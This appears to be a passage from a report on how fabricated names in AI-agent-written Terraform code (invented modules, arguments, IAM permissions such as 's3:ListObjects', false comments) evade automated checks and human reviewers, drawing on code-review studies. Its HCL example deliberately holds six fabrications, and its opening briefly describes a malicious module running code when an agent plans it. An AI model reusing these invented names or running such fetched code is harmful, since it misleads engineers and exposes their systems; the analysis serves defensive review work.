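Their research covers Python and JavaScript, but Terraform modules look similarly exposed. A module can include a lookup that runs a program on whatever machine computes the plan. If an agent fetched a malicious module and ran a plan to test its work, the program could run before any reviewer opened the pull request. A later review could keep the module out of the shared files, but it couldn't undo what the program had already done.

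### Six fabrications in one change

The change below contains six fabrications. An engineer asked for a log bucket, a server to collect the logs, and a policy that lets a program read them.

```hcl
module "archive" {
  source = "acme/log-bucket/aws"
}

data "aws_iam_policy" "audit" {
  name = "AmazonS3AuditAccess"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "logs" {
  bucket            = "example-team-logs"
  enable_versioning = true

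  # prevent_destroy makes this bucket impossible to delete
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "collector" {
  ami           = var.image_id
  instance_type = "t3.tiny"
}

resource "aws_iam_policy" "read_logs" {
  name = "read-logs"
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListObjects"]
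      Resource = [aws_s3_bucket.logs.arn, "${aws_s3_bucket.logs.arn}/*"]
    }]
  })
}
```

The `data` block looks up a ready-made Amazon policy. In this example, nobody has published the `acme` module, the agent runs every check up to the policy rules before it opens a pull request, and the team's rules cover only encryption and public access.

| Fabrication | Parse | Fetch | Validate | Plan | Policy rules | Reviewer | Apply |
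| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module `acme/log-bucket/aws` | Passes | Stopped | – | – | – | Never sees it | – |
| Argument `enable_versioning` | Passes | Passes | Stopped | – | – | Never sees it | – |
| Amazon policy `AmazonS3AuditAccess` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stopped | – | Never sees it | – |
| Machine size `t3.tiny` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Sees it | Stopped |
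| Permission `s3:ListObjects` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Sees it | Reaches production |
| Comment about `prevent_destroy` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Sees it | Reaches production |

The agent would run into the first three one at a time, because Terraform doesn't reach the next stage until the previous one succeeds. It might remove the module, since the file already declares a bucket, and then move versioning into its own block. When the plan fails, it might replace `AmazonS3AuditAccess` with `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess`, a real policy that allows reading every bucket in the account. The reviewer would then no longer have a fabrication to catch, but would have to check whether anyone intended access that broad.

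If the reviewer misses `t3.tiny`, AWS refuses to create the server. The bucket and the policy don't depend on the server, so Terraform will probably have created both by the time the apply fails. TFLint, a separate tool that checks code against a list of AWS machine sizes, would have reported the error much earlier.

The wrong permission causes no error when the code is applied. The program can fetch a log file by name, but it gets "Access denied" when it tries to list the bucket's contents. Access Analyzer would have caught the wrong permission before the review. The comment may go unnoticed for years, until someone relies on it and removes the block.

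The table would change if the agent could run different checks. Some teams don't give their agents cloud credentials. Those agents can't run the lookup, so the invented Amazon policy reaches the pull request and fails at a later plan. If a team added TFLint and Access Analyzer to the agent's checks, the reviewer would only have the comment left to find.

### What is left for the reviewer

Agents that run these checks themselves remove the fabrications that can be found without judgement. Knowing the AWS provider's arguments is then of little use to a reviewer, because validation has already rejected the wrong ones. To catch the three fabrications left in the example, a reviewer needs to know machine sizes, S3's irregular permission names, and what `prevent_destroy` does when someone removes its block. In other files, the reviewer might need to know a traffic controller's annotations or a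 Linux command's options.

The errors that get past automatic checks are also sparse. A first draft from an older model could contain several invented arguments, and finding one might prompt a reviewer to look for others. After an agent has repaired the file, a single wrong permission may remain among dozens of correct names that a lookup would confirm.

None of the benchmarks re-examines the files that passed, so it is unknown how often those files contain fabrications. Running Access Analyzer over the IAM policies in Jouini's 157 passing files would give a first count of one kind of fabrication that passes the checks.

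## What human reviewers find and what they miss

Reviewers more often raise problems with how easy code is to read and change than with whether it works. Studies of companies, students and open-source projects have found this. These findings give a fair idea of where reviewers direct their attention, but not of what share of defects they catch. The experiments that come closest to measuring that share didn't include fabricated interfaces or features.

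### What reviewers comment on

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. Reviewers raised 388 issues at the company and 371 in the student groups. About 75% were evolvability defects, such as uninformative names, which make the code harder to understand or modify but don't affect how the program behaves. Functional defects, which can make the program fail, accounted for about 20% of the issues at the company and 13% among the students, and the rest were false alarms.

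Two of the study's categories of functional defect resemble fabrications. An interface defect is a mistake in using another part of the software, such as a library or a database. Reviewers found some of these, mostly at the company, where they were missing or incorrect function calls and parameters. A support defect is a mistake in supporting systems and libraries or their configuration, such as using the wrong version of an external library. Reviewers found none of these, and Mäntylä and Lassenius think a reviewer is very unlikely to detect one by reading code.

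That is a judgement, though, and the count of zero only weakly supports it. Nobody knew how many support defects the code contained, so there may have been none to find. The programmers had also tested the code before the review, which would probably have exposed any call to a function that doesn't exist. The interface defects that reviewers caught were therefore most likely misuses of real functions.

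Code reviews at Microsoft found defects less often than programmers wanted. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code for 44% of the programmers, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Most of the defect comments pointed out simple logic errors. Some developers complained in interviews that colleagues look for formatting mistakes because those are easy to find.

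Only 12 of the 570 comments directed the author to an outside resource, such as internal documentation or a website. Reviewers may have checked documentation more often without saying so, but if they had often cited it to settle questions, more of the comments would probably mention it.

Comments can also overstate what a review achieves, since programmers ignore some of them. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) therefore classified over 1,400 changes that programmers made to their code during review. The researchers considered more than 30 projects that claimed to review code, but only two did so consistently. Between 69% and 81% of the changes, depending on the sample, improved maintainability without altering what the program did. In two of the three samples, more than half of the tasks passed review with no changes.

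Changes to code comments made up about 20% of the total, and changes to identifiers, the names in the code, about 10%. So reviewers pay attention to comments and names, which is where many surviving fabrications are. But they mostly judge whether a name is clear and follows the team's conventions, and an invented name can easily pass that test. For example, the invented permission `s3:ListObjects` describes the operation better than the real one, `s3:ListBucket`. The false comment about `prevent_destroy` in the earlier example would also pass a readability check, because it is short, clear and right beside the setting it describes.

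### How many defects reviewers catch

A detection rate is the share of defects that reviewers find, which is different from the share of their comments that concern defects. If a reviewer finds the only defect in a file and writes one comment about it and nine about style, the detection rate is 100%, but only 10% of the comments concern defects.

Some figures cited about review are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites a Microsoft paper's conclusion that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a much more favourable estimate, that reviews catch 60% of the defects in a product. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in commits that reviewers approved.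 That figure counts reviews rather than bugs. A review that caught four bugs and missed a fifth would count as a failure, so the share of bugs caught could be well above 46%.

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing the total number of defects. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) faced this problem at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment, in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. Over 18 months, they followed 88 inspections of a new compiler, drawing reviewers from a pool of 11 professional developers. Reviewers read the code alone and then met to go through it together. The researchers randomly assigned the number of reviewers, the number of sessions, and whether the code's author repaired defects between sessions.

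Only 18% of the issues these teams recorded were true defects. Another 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% needed no change. Teams of two found as many defects as teams of four, while single reviewers found fewer.

Porter and colleagues could not calculate a detection rate, but one of their results suggests that individual reviewers missed many defects. In teams of two and of four, the median overlap between the defects that reviewers found while reading alone was zero. If two reviewers had each found half of the defects independently, both would have found about a third of the defects on their combined list. This evidence is weak, because reviewers who look for different kinds of defect will also have little overlap in what they find.

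The same group then fitted a statistical model to the 88 inspections to investigate why some found so many more defects than others (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*). The table gives the sum of squares for each factor, which measures how much that factor accounts for the variation in the number of defects found.

| Factor | Sum of squares |
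| --- | --- |
| Number of reviewers | 2.65 |
| Number of sessions | 1.12 |
| Repair between sessions | 4.01 |
| Size of the code | 59.63 |
| Part of the compiler it belongs to | 43.76 |
| Presence of reviewer B | 32.60 |
| Presence of reviewer F | 34.67 |

Whether reviewers B and F took part accounted for almost nine times as much variation as all three process features combined. This probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the model selected B and F from 11 reviewers after the fact. The data also come from a single project with a small staff. But if reviewers vary this much on ordinary defects, they could easily vary more on fabrications, because catching one from memory requires knowing a specific name.

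Beller and colleagues found no such effect. In 973 tasks from one of their two projects, the choice of reviewer made no significant difference to the number of changes that followed. But they counted changes of every kind, most of which concerned maintainability, and reviewers who ask for a similar number of changes can still differ greatly in how many defects they notice. Some of the developers had also worked together for more than eight years, and one of them thought the review process had given the team a common understanding of how to write code.

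Researchers can plant defects themselves so that they know how many there are to find. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, inserted vulnerable code into the web application Anchor CMS and asked developers to find it.

More recent experiments have tested what helps reviewers find security vulnerabilities. One was an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom reported three or more years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the code change. In another experiment, many participants who had missed a vulnerability found it after being warned that it existed, but 60 still could not.

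Reviewers often miss defects they know enough to catch because they aren't looking for them. A warning may help less with fabrications than with missing security checks. Someone who knows how attackers exploit unchecked input can reread the code and see that the check is missing. Rereading `s3:ListObjects` doesn't show that the permission doesn't exist, so the warning would help only if it led the reviewer to open AWS's documentation.

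The experiments above used application code, and no similar experiment appears to have used nonexistent interfaces, so applying the results to fabrications in infrastructure code is an inference.

### Why a fabrication is hard to see

Many defects that reviewers catch conflict with something else the reviewer can see. A comment might give a retention period of 90 days while the setting below it is 30, or a policy for the logs bucket might refer to the backups bucket. A reviewer can find either error by comparing two lines. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that reviewers may easily spot obvious errors of syntax or logic within the changed lines.

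A reviewer could understand every line of a change and compare them all without finding a fabrication, because the lines can be consistent with each other. In the earlier example, the engineer asked for a policy that lets a program read the logs. The policy is named `read-logs`, it applies to the correct bucket, and its two permissions appear to let the program fetch and list objects. The only evidence that `s3:ListObjects` doesn't exist is in AWS's list of permissions, which is not part of the change.

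An invented setting can be harder to catch when the code and its description agree. An agent that invents a setting may use the same name in the code, in a comment and in the pull request. A reviewer may take the three mentions as confirmation, even though they all come from the same model.

A file can also look correct when the model has left out something the engineer asked for, such as encryption. A reviewer who knows what the team wanted can notice the omission. That knowledge doesn't help with an invented permission for listing logs, because the team did want the program to list them.

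Reviewers can resolve doubts in other ways, but these work less well for AI-generated infrastructure code. At Microsoft, reviewers who didn't understand a change would try running the code, email the author, or talk to them in person. Running infrastructure code safely would require a trial account and a test that uses the permission in question. When an agent wrote the code, the engineer who opened the pull request may know no more about the name than the reviewer.

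### Estimating the detection rate

A reviewer can catch a fabricated name by lookup or by recognition, and a simple formula combines them. Let *c* be the chance that the reviewer looks the name up, *h* the chance that a lookup exposes it, and *r* the chance that the reviewer recognises it as false without a lookup. The chance of catching the fabrication, *p*, is then:

**p = c·h + (1 − c)·r**

Here c·h is the chance of catching the name by lookup, and (1 − c)·r is the chance of catching it from memory. The detection rate is *p* averaged over many fabrications.

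Nobody appears to have measured these quantities, so any values are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer looks up one name in five, a lookup exposes a false name 95% of the time, and the reviewer recognises one in ten of the false names that they don't look up. Then:

p = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27

The reviewer would catch about one fabrication in four (27%). If a change contained three, and catching one didn't affect the chance of catching the others, the reviewer would find all three 2% of the time (0.27³) and miss all three 39% of the time.

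| Assumption | c | h | r | Catches one | Catches all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 27% | 2% |
| Recognises most false names | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 75% | 42% |
| Looks up most names | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 78% | 47% |
| Looks up most names, but lookups are unreliable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 42% | 7% |

From the starting values, ten more percentage points of lookup add 8.5 points to the detection rate, and ten more points of recognition add 8. Lookup is much easier to increase, because a team can ask its reviewers to look things up more often starting tomorrow, whereas learning a cloud provider's vocabulary takes years.

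How well a lookup works depends on the kind of fabrication. A reviewer can use the provider schema to check whether a Terraform argument exists, and can check permissions almost as reliably in AWS's documentation, so *h* should be close to 1 for both. It is probably lower for a claim in a comment. A reviewer who looked up `prevent_destroy` would find that the setting exists, but would have to read further to learn its limits. Checking that a package exists would not expose a fabricated name that an attacker has registered.

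The 2% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If instead one reviewer in five looked up every name and the other four looked up none, the average detection rate could still be 27%, but the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer catches all three fabrications would rise to 17%. Almost all of that chance would come from the reviewers who look up every name, so the choice of reviewer would matter a great deal, much as it did at Lucent. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, because someone who finds one false name has good reason to check the rest.

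A second reviewer also helps. Two independent reviewers who each had a 27% chance of catching a given fabrication would together catch it 47% of the time. The real gain is perhaps smaller, because colleagues tend to use the same services, so a name that one doesn't know is likely to be unfamiliar to the other. The low overlap in Porter and colleagues' experiment is encouraging for ordinary defects, where a second person may think of a case that the first did not, but less so for a name that neither has seen.

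An experiment could estimate all three quantities by planting fabrications in realistic changes and recording which names reviewers looked up. It would also need some changes without fabrications, to measure how often reviewers reject real names.

### Experts and odd names

The starting values may be too pessimistic for people who know a service well. An engineer who writes S3 policies every week has probably seen the "Access denied" error caused by omitting `s3:ListBucket`, and could immediately recognize `s3:ListObjects` as invalid. Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers' comments about defects addressed simple matters, including common configuration values, so reviewers can catch this sort of detail in practice.

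*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire in which 34 practitioners and researchers rated most types of bug as easy to identify, especially in editors that check code as someone types. These ratings are limited evidence about human review, because people can't report bugs they never noticed and an editor's live checks are a form of automatic lookup. For Terraform, these checks would mostly flag invented arguments that validation already rejects, and would usually miss a false permission inside a policy.

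Reviewers also tend to have the most expertise where models make the fewest mistakes. GPT-4o invented far more cloud functions when the function it needed was rare in public code. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a test on 200 pieces of code from a Huawei project. Four small models, now outdated, invented an average of 12.75% of the interfaces when the task called for a third-party library, but 85.25% when it called for the project's own code. The project's developers might recognise those false names, but an outside expert could not. In Terraform, however, validation checks the arguments passed to a team's own modules, so it catches many invented versions of the names the team knows best before a reviewer sees them.

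In the formula, *r* is the share of surviving fabrications that an expert would recognise, which may be much lower than the share of all names they know. Suppose an expert recognises 80% of false names in familiar services and 10% elsewhere, and one surviving fabrication in four is in a familiar service. Then *r* is about 0.28 and, with the other values unchanged, the detection rate rises from 27% to 41%, but the expert still misses more than half.

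A name that looks odd can prompt an experienced reviewer to look it up, even if they aren't certain it is false. This makes *c* higher for suspicious names than for ordinary ones, and it is probably how reviewers catch many fabrications in services they only partly know. But models often invent names that look more regular than the real ones. Someone comparing the two S3 permissions might look up `s3:ListBucket`, because it seems a strange name for permission to list objects, and accept `s3:ListObjects` without checking. Nearly correct names are also easy to miss. When an invented package name is one character away from a real one, as many in Churilov's study were, a reviewer who reads quickly may mistake it for the real one.

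## How speed, change size and familiarity affect detection

Reviewers tend to report fewer defects per line when they read quickly or have a lot to read. Two widely quoted limits, 400 lines at a time and 500 lines an hour, come from a study at Cisco. They are sensible rules of thumb, but the evidence for the exact numbers is fairly weak. They also help less with fabrications than with ordinary defects, because reading slowly doesn't make a false name easier to recognize.

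### The Cisco study

SmartBear, which sells code review software, ran the study with the team that made MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing product. It summarised the results in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents had to put every change through SmartBear's tool before adding it to the shared code. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. If the developers reviewed all of those lines, the average change was 1,280 lines long, though a few very large changes could have raised that average considerably.

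The tool recorded the time and the number of lines, but its defect records weren't reliable enough to use. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the full write-up, SmartBear picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. It counted a defect for each code change that would not have happened without the review. By that definition, renaming a confusing variable and fixing a crash each count as one defect. Readability changes probably made up most of the total, as they did in the reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied.

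Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but found none in 61% of the reviews. SmartBear derived three limits from the data.

| | Advice | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 200 lines at a time, 400 at most | Defects found per line drop sharply above 200 lines |
| Speed | Below 300 to 500 lines an hour | Above 450 lines an hour, defects found per line are below average in 87% of cases |
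| Session | 60 minutes, 90 at most | Reviewers find far fewer defects after about an hour |

The session limit rests partly on a faulty inference from the other two. AgileConnection argues that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. But someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour respects both limits and takes two hours. Together, the two limits mean that 400 lines should take at least an hour, but they set no maximum. Better support for the session limit is that reviewers find fewer defects after an hour, which fits common experience of how long people can concentrate.

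### How far to trust the limits

SmartBear counted the defects that reviewers found but didn't know how many the code contained. If a review found nothing, the code may have had no defects, or the reviewer may have missed them all. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* nevertheless says that a review within the limits should find 70% to 90% of the defects. The Cisco data can't support that figure, because calculating it requires the total number of defects, which nobody knew.

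The 87% is also less striking than it looks, because the 61% of sampled reviews that found nothing were below average whatever their speed.

Defects found per line can fall as changes get larger, even if reviewers stay equally careful. A large change may include a moved file or a long table of test data, where there is little to find, while a small one is more likely to be a repair to a tricky function. The effect of speed is also hard to isolate, because reviewers chose their own pace. Describing a defect takes time, so a reviewer who finds several will be slower for that reason alone.

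The findings don't fit together well either. SmartBear reported that reviewers found a roughly constant number of defects per hour, whatever the size of the review, and told teams to expect about 15. It also found no clear relationship between the size of a change and how fast people read it. But the number of defects found per line is just the number per hour divided by the lines read per hour:

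**defects per line = defects per hour ÷ lines per hour**

If neither quantity on the right depends on size, the one on the left shouldn't either, yet SmartBear reports a dramatic drop above 200 lines. This may be partly because the measure is very unstable for small changes. A single defect in a 20-line change is 50 per thousand lines. The hourly rate may also be less constant than SmartBear suggests, since its evidence is that 94% of reviews, including those that found no defects, found fewer than 20 an hour.

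The same formula suggests that detection declines gradually as reviewers speed up, with no sharp drop at the speed limit. At 15 defects an hour, a reviewer would find 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 33 at 450 and 15 at 1,000. The average in the study was 32, so a reviewer who finds defects at a steady hourly rate would fall below average at about 470 lines an hour, close to SmartBear's threshold of 450. On this reading, detection falls because each line gets less time, and halving the reading speed would roughly double the defects found per thousand lines, whether from 800 lines an hour to 400 or from 400 to 200.

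SmartBear also had a product to sell, and it publishes a Cisco team's endorsement of the tool next to its description of the study. This commercial interest is a reason to doubt its claim that lightweight reviews find as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time, especially since no Cisco team formally inspected the same code for comparison. It is less of a reason to doubt the recommended limits, since a vendor gains little by recommending 400 lines rather than 600.

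SmartBear's result on author notes is also relevant to code from agents. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. SmartBear considered two explanations. Authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed to. SmartBear read a sample of the reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised points about other lines. That shows the reviewers were paying attention, but not how many defects they missed in the lines with notes. The blogger who summarised the study found the second explanation more convincing.

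Agents usually explain their changes at length. If the notes helped at Cisco because people rechecked their work while writing them, an agent's notes will help only if the agent also rechecks its work. An agent can clearly explain why a program needs the `s3:ListObjects` permission even though no such permission exists.

### Other evidence on speed and size

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides better evidence on speed. Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own code and log their time and every defect they find. These include defects found later in testing, which give an estimate of how many the review missed. Review speed made a significant difference even after they accounted for the developers' ability. Code reviews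 at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects.

That pace is half of SmartBear's 400 lines an hour, and the reviews could still miss almost half of the defects. These developers were checking their own work, so they knew what each line was for but could easily repeat the mistaken belief behind an error. A colleague is less likely to share that belief but knows less about the code's purpose, so the figures may not apply to reviews of someone else's code.

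The best-documented comparison of change sizes comes from *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014), which studied email reviews in six projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. The changes were small, with a median of 11 to 35 lines depending on the project and on whether review came before or after the change was committed. When a change doubled from 17 lines to 34, reviewers raised only 12% more issues, so the number of issues per line fell by 44%.

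This is the same pattern as at Cisco, and it appears well below SmartBear's 200-line limit. It needs similar caution, because the issues include questions and false alarms, and because Rigby and colleagues left out changes that received no reply. Every review in the data therefore has at least one issue, which by itself raises the number of issues per line for small changes.

Doubling the number of reviewers, for instance from one to two, was associated with 46% more issues, a much larger effect than that of change size. This may be partly because contentious changes attract more reviewers. The average review also took about 28 hours longer with one more reviewer, but less than two hours longer when the change doubled in size.

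At a company that makes routers and switches, code changes with more lines took longer to review but received fewer messages. Witter dos Santos and Nunes (2018) reported this in *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development*, which examined 8,329 reviews by a project with 201 members over 72 weeks. As in an agent workflow, the reviewers mostly read code that had already passed its tests. Automatic checks compiled and tested each change, usually within 15 minutes, and rejected it if a critical test failed. Researchers at Microsoft also found a drawback to larger changes, as the share of useful comments fell when the number of files in a change grew.

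A file's position in a long change probably affects detection too, because reviewers who read the files in order reach the last ones when they are most tired. Review tools often list files alphabetically, so reviewers might read an access policy in `storage.tf` more quickly than the same policy in `access.tf`.

In all these settings, the number of comments does not increase in proportion to the amount of code. It is less clear how much of the shortfall consists of missed defects, and none of the studies has separate results for nonexistent names. Extra time helps a reviewer catch a nonexistent name only if they use some of it to look names up. The speed data can't separate lookups from careful reading, since both reduce the number of lines read per hour.

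### Familiarity with the code and with the cloud

Comments are more likely to be useful when the reviewer has reviewed the file before. The Microsoft researchers classified about 1.5 million comments from reviews in five of the company's products, including Azure and Office. Depending on the product, 32% to 37% of comments were useful when someone was reviewing a file for the first time, compared with 65% to 71% when they had reviewed it before. The share rose until about the fifth review and then levelled off. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, quotes similar figures from another 2015 paper by Microsoft staff, possibly drawn from the same data.

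Having edited a file helped reviewers less than having reviewed it before. Editing experience raised the share of useful comments by 1 to 11 percentage points, and reviewers who had edited a file ten times did no better than those who had edited it once. New employees' comments were least useful in their first three months, but became as useful as those of more experienced colleagues within about a year.

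A comment counted as useful did not necessarily identify a defect, however. The researchers used a program to classify the comments, mainly by whether someone then changed the code within a line of the comment, and it misclassified about one in six. Small points of style counted as useful if the author acted on them. Questions often counted as not useful, because many came from people who had misunderstood the code. But a question may expose a fabrication, as when a newcomer asks whether `s3:ListObjects` is a real permission, which it isn't. Newcomers will also ask about real permissions such as `s3:ListBucket`, and a team that wants questions that expose fabrications has to spend some time answering these too.

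Other measures of experience show smaller effects. In the open-source projects, doubling a reviewer's recent activity was associated with 2.8% more issues, and doubling their time on the project with 2% more. Reviewers there choose changes in areas they know, so the comparison may include few unfamiliar reviewers. Witter dos Santos and Nunes also cite work by McIntosh and colleagues (2014) that links review to fewer defects after release, mainly where reviews cover enough of the code and reviewers participate actively. Counting defects after release is a better measure than counting comments, but a reviewer can participate actively without knowing a particular cloud service.

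The errors a reviewer can catch in infrastructure code depend on what the reviewer is familiar with. Suppose two people review the policy that contains `s3:ListObjects`. One has maintained the repository for three years but has always left permissions to a colleague. The other joined last week after years of writing S3 policies elsewhere. The maintainer knows which program reads the logs and whether it should be able to list the whole bucket. The newcomer doesn't know this, but recognises that the permission doesn't exist. By Microsoft's measure, the maintainer would probably be the better reviewer, because most comments concern the team's own code and conventions.

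Knowing the repository helps with the intent check, but only knowledge of the cloud provider's interface raises the chance of recognition, the *r* in the detection formula. A partial exception is when the real name already appears elsewhere in the same files. A maintainer who has seen `s3:ListBucket` in ten other policies may wonder why this one is different, even without knowing anything about S3. This doesn't help when the team is using a service for the first time.

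Teams that assign reviewers automatically usually choose people who know the repository. The router company used a plug-in that invites whoever last changed the affected files. If an agent made those changes, the plug-in may invite an engineer who approved the code without writing any of it and never had to learn the names the provider uses.

### A time budget for one change

Suppose an agent opens a pull request with 1,200 lines and 150 distinct names that come from the provider. At 300 lines an hour, reading it takes four hours. Looking up each name once, at 30 seconds a name, takes another 75 minutes. The 150 names and 30 seconds are illustrative, and the table shows how the total depends on reading speed.

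| Lines an hour | Reading only | Reading and 150 lookups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 6 h | 7 h 15 min |
| 300 | 4 h | 5 h 15 min |
| 500 | 2 h 24 min | 3 h 39 min |
| 1,000 | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 27 min |

At 300 lines an hour, the full job would take four sessions of up to 90 minutes, or six of up to an hour. Few reviewers will spend most of a working day on one pull request. They are more likely to speed up, skip the lookups or both. At 1,000 lines an hour, the reading fits into one long session, but SmartBear concludes that a reviewer working at that speed isn't really looking at the code.

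Most of the 150 lookups are unnecessary, though, because validation has already checked the resource types, arguments and blocks against the provider schema. If that covers 130 of the names, the remaining 20, such as permissions and machine sizes, take ten minutes to look up. A reviewer with only one hour could check all 20 and still read 250 lines, compared with 300 lines without the lookups. The difference of 50 lines is about 4% of the change.

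This is an unusually good trade, but it takes a little more work than the example suggests, because the reviewer first has to find the 20 names among 1,200 lines. Permissions and machine sizes appear in predictable places, so a text search finds most of them quickly. Claims in comments are harder to find, because any sentence could contain one, and they take longer than 30 seconds to check.

### Whether line limits suit infrastructure code

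The limits come from application code, where a line is a rough measure of how much there is to understand. Infrastructure files fit this less well. A firewall rule in Terraform may contain the following line:

```hcl
cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
```

In a rule for incoming traffic, the address range 0.0.0.0/0 accepts connections from any IPv4 address on the internet. Changing an internal address range to this value is a one-line edit, and a reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would spend 12 seconds on it. SmartBear makes an exception for such short changes and recommends spending at least five minutes on any review, even of a single line, because one line can affect the whole system.

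Other infrastructure files are long but contain little that is new. A file that declares 40 log buckets in the same way might run to 600 lines and use only 15 distinct names. The 400-line limit is too strict for looking up those names, since each needs checking only once. A reviewer could also study the first bucket carefully and compare the rest with it, but repetition can hide a difference. If 39 of the buckets block public access and one doesn't, a reviewer who has stopped reading closely by the tenth may miss the exception. A program would compare the blocks better than a person.

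The number of lines edited can also be a poor measure of a change's effect. Terraform can create many similar resources from a single block, so a three-line edit might alter 50 resources. The plan would list all 50, so the change would look larger there than in the code.

The closest evidence comes from Microsoft, where 70% of review comments on source files were useful, compared with 65% on build files, which control how a program is put together, 57% on one common type of configuration file, and 53% on makefiles, a type of build file. The researchers suggest that changes to these supporting files have effects that are harder to judge, and that reviewers pay the files less attention. Terraform code is somewhat different, but its effects are also hard to judge because they appear in a system outside the file. A reviewer may need more time for each important line than the limits for application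 code allow, and much less for the rest.

### When agents produce more code

The open-source figures predate coding agents and describe changes far smaller than what an agent can write at once. The complete architectures in Shaw's benchmark averaged about 50 resources. At ten lines per resource, that is about 500 lines, which is about 14 times the largest median in the open-source projects and above SmartBear's maximum.

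More changes would strain review as well. Rigby and colleagues compared the number of reviews each month with the number of changes developers made. When review came after a change was committed, the two had correlations between 0.73 and 0.82 in three of the four projects. When review had to come first, as it does with a pull request, the link was weaker, and only Linux and FreeBSD had correlations above 0.5. Much of the difference may come from changes that reviewers ignored. On FreeBSD, 66% of the contributions sent to the mailing list got no reply. Developers on these projects said they would rather ignore a change than rush the review.

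Reviewers can't easily read slowly when a colleague is waiting for approval. If agents let one engineer submit 3,000 lines a day, a reviewer reading carefully at 300 lines an hour would need ten hours to check them. The changes would have to wait, or reviewers would have to read faster than any of the recommended speeds.

A post on Entropic Thoughts suggests that if a developer produces more than about 300 lines a day, reviewers should check the most important 300 and leave the rest unreviewed. For infrastructure code, a reviewer might check the access policies and network rules and skip the labels. This is probably better than skimming everything, but the reviewer has to recognize which lines matter. A made-up Kubernetes annotation that is supposed to force encrypted connections looks much like a label, so a reviewer in a hurry could skip it.

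## How polished code and AI labels change reviewers' judgement

Reviewers who can't read everything closely often choose which lines to check by how the code looks. AI-generated code tends to look good even when it is wrong, so appearance may be a poor guide. Many reviewers know this and distrust code they believe a model wrote. In experiments, labelling code as AI-generated has made people look at it for longer, and in one small study the label helped them find and repair ordinary bugs. None of these experiments shows that a label helps reviewers catch fabrications.

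### Why fluent code may be harder to judge

Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand usually has to understand it first, or the change won't work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI assistance removes this safeguard. A reviewer can approve a generated change that has passed its tests without understanding it, and nothing reveals that lack of understanding. Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, which people often do badly. Spinellis cites research in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener.

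That illusion is weaker for plain facts than for explanations, and whether `s3:ListObjects` exists is a plain fact. Reviewers who asked themselves whether they knew the permission was real might well answer no, but a fluent file gives them little reason to ask.

People make mistakes for reasons such as overload, overconfidence or a lapse of attention, and Spinellis thinks an experienced reviewer can often find the fault by thinking about the problem differently. A language model builds its output from probable next words, so its mistakes tend to look plausible too. Human mistakes may also come with visible signs. An engineer who is unsure of a permission name might leave a note to check it, or paste in a line that doesn't match the file's style, whereas a model can write an invented name as neatly as a real one.

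Signs of carelessness could help reviewers choose which changes to read closely. In a hypothetical set of 100 human-written changes, 20 contain a defect. Eight of those 20 look careless, and so do eight of the 80 sound changes. A reviewer who closely reads only the 16 careless-looking changes will cover 40% of the defective ones. If generated changes look equally tidy whether or not they contain a defect, an equally skilled reviewer can't use appearance to choose among them, and closely reading any 16 of 100 will cover only about 16% of the defective ones on average.

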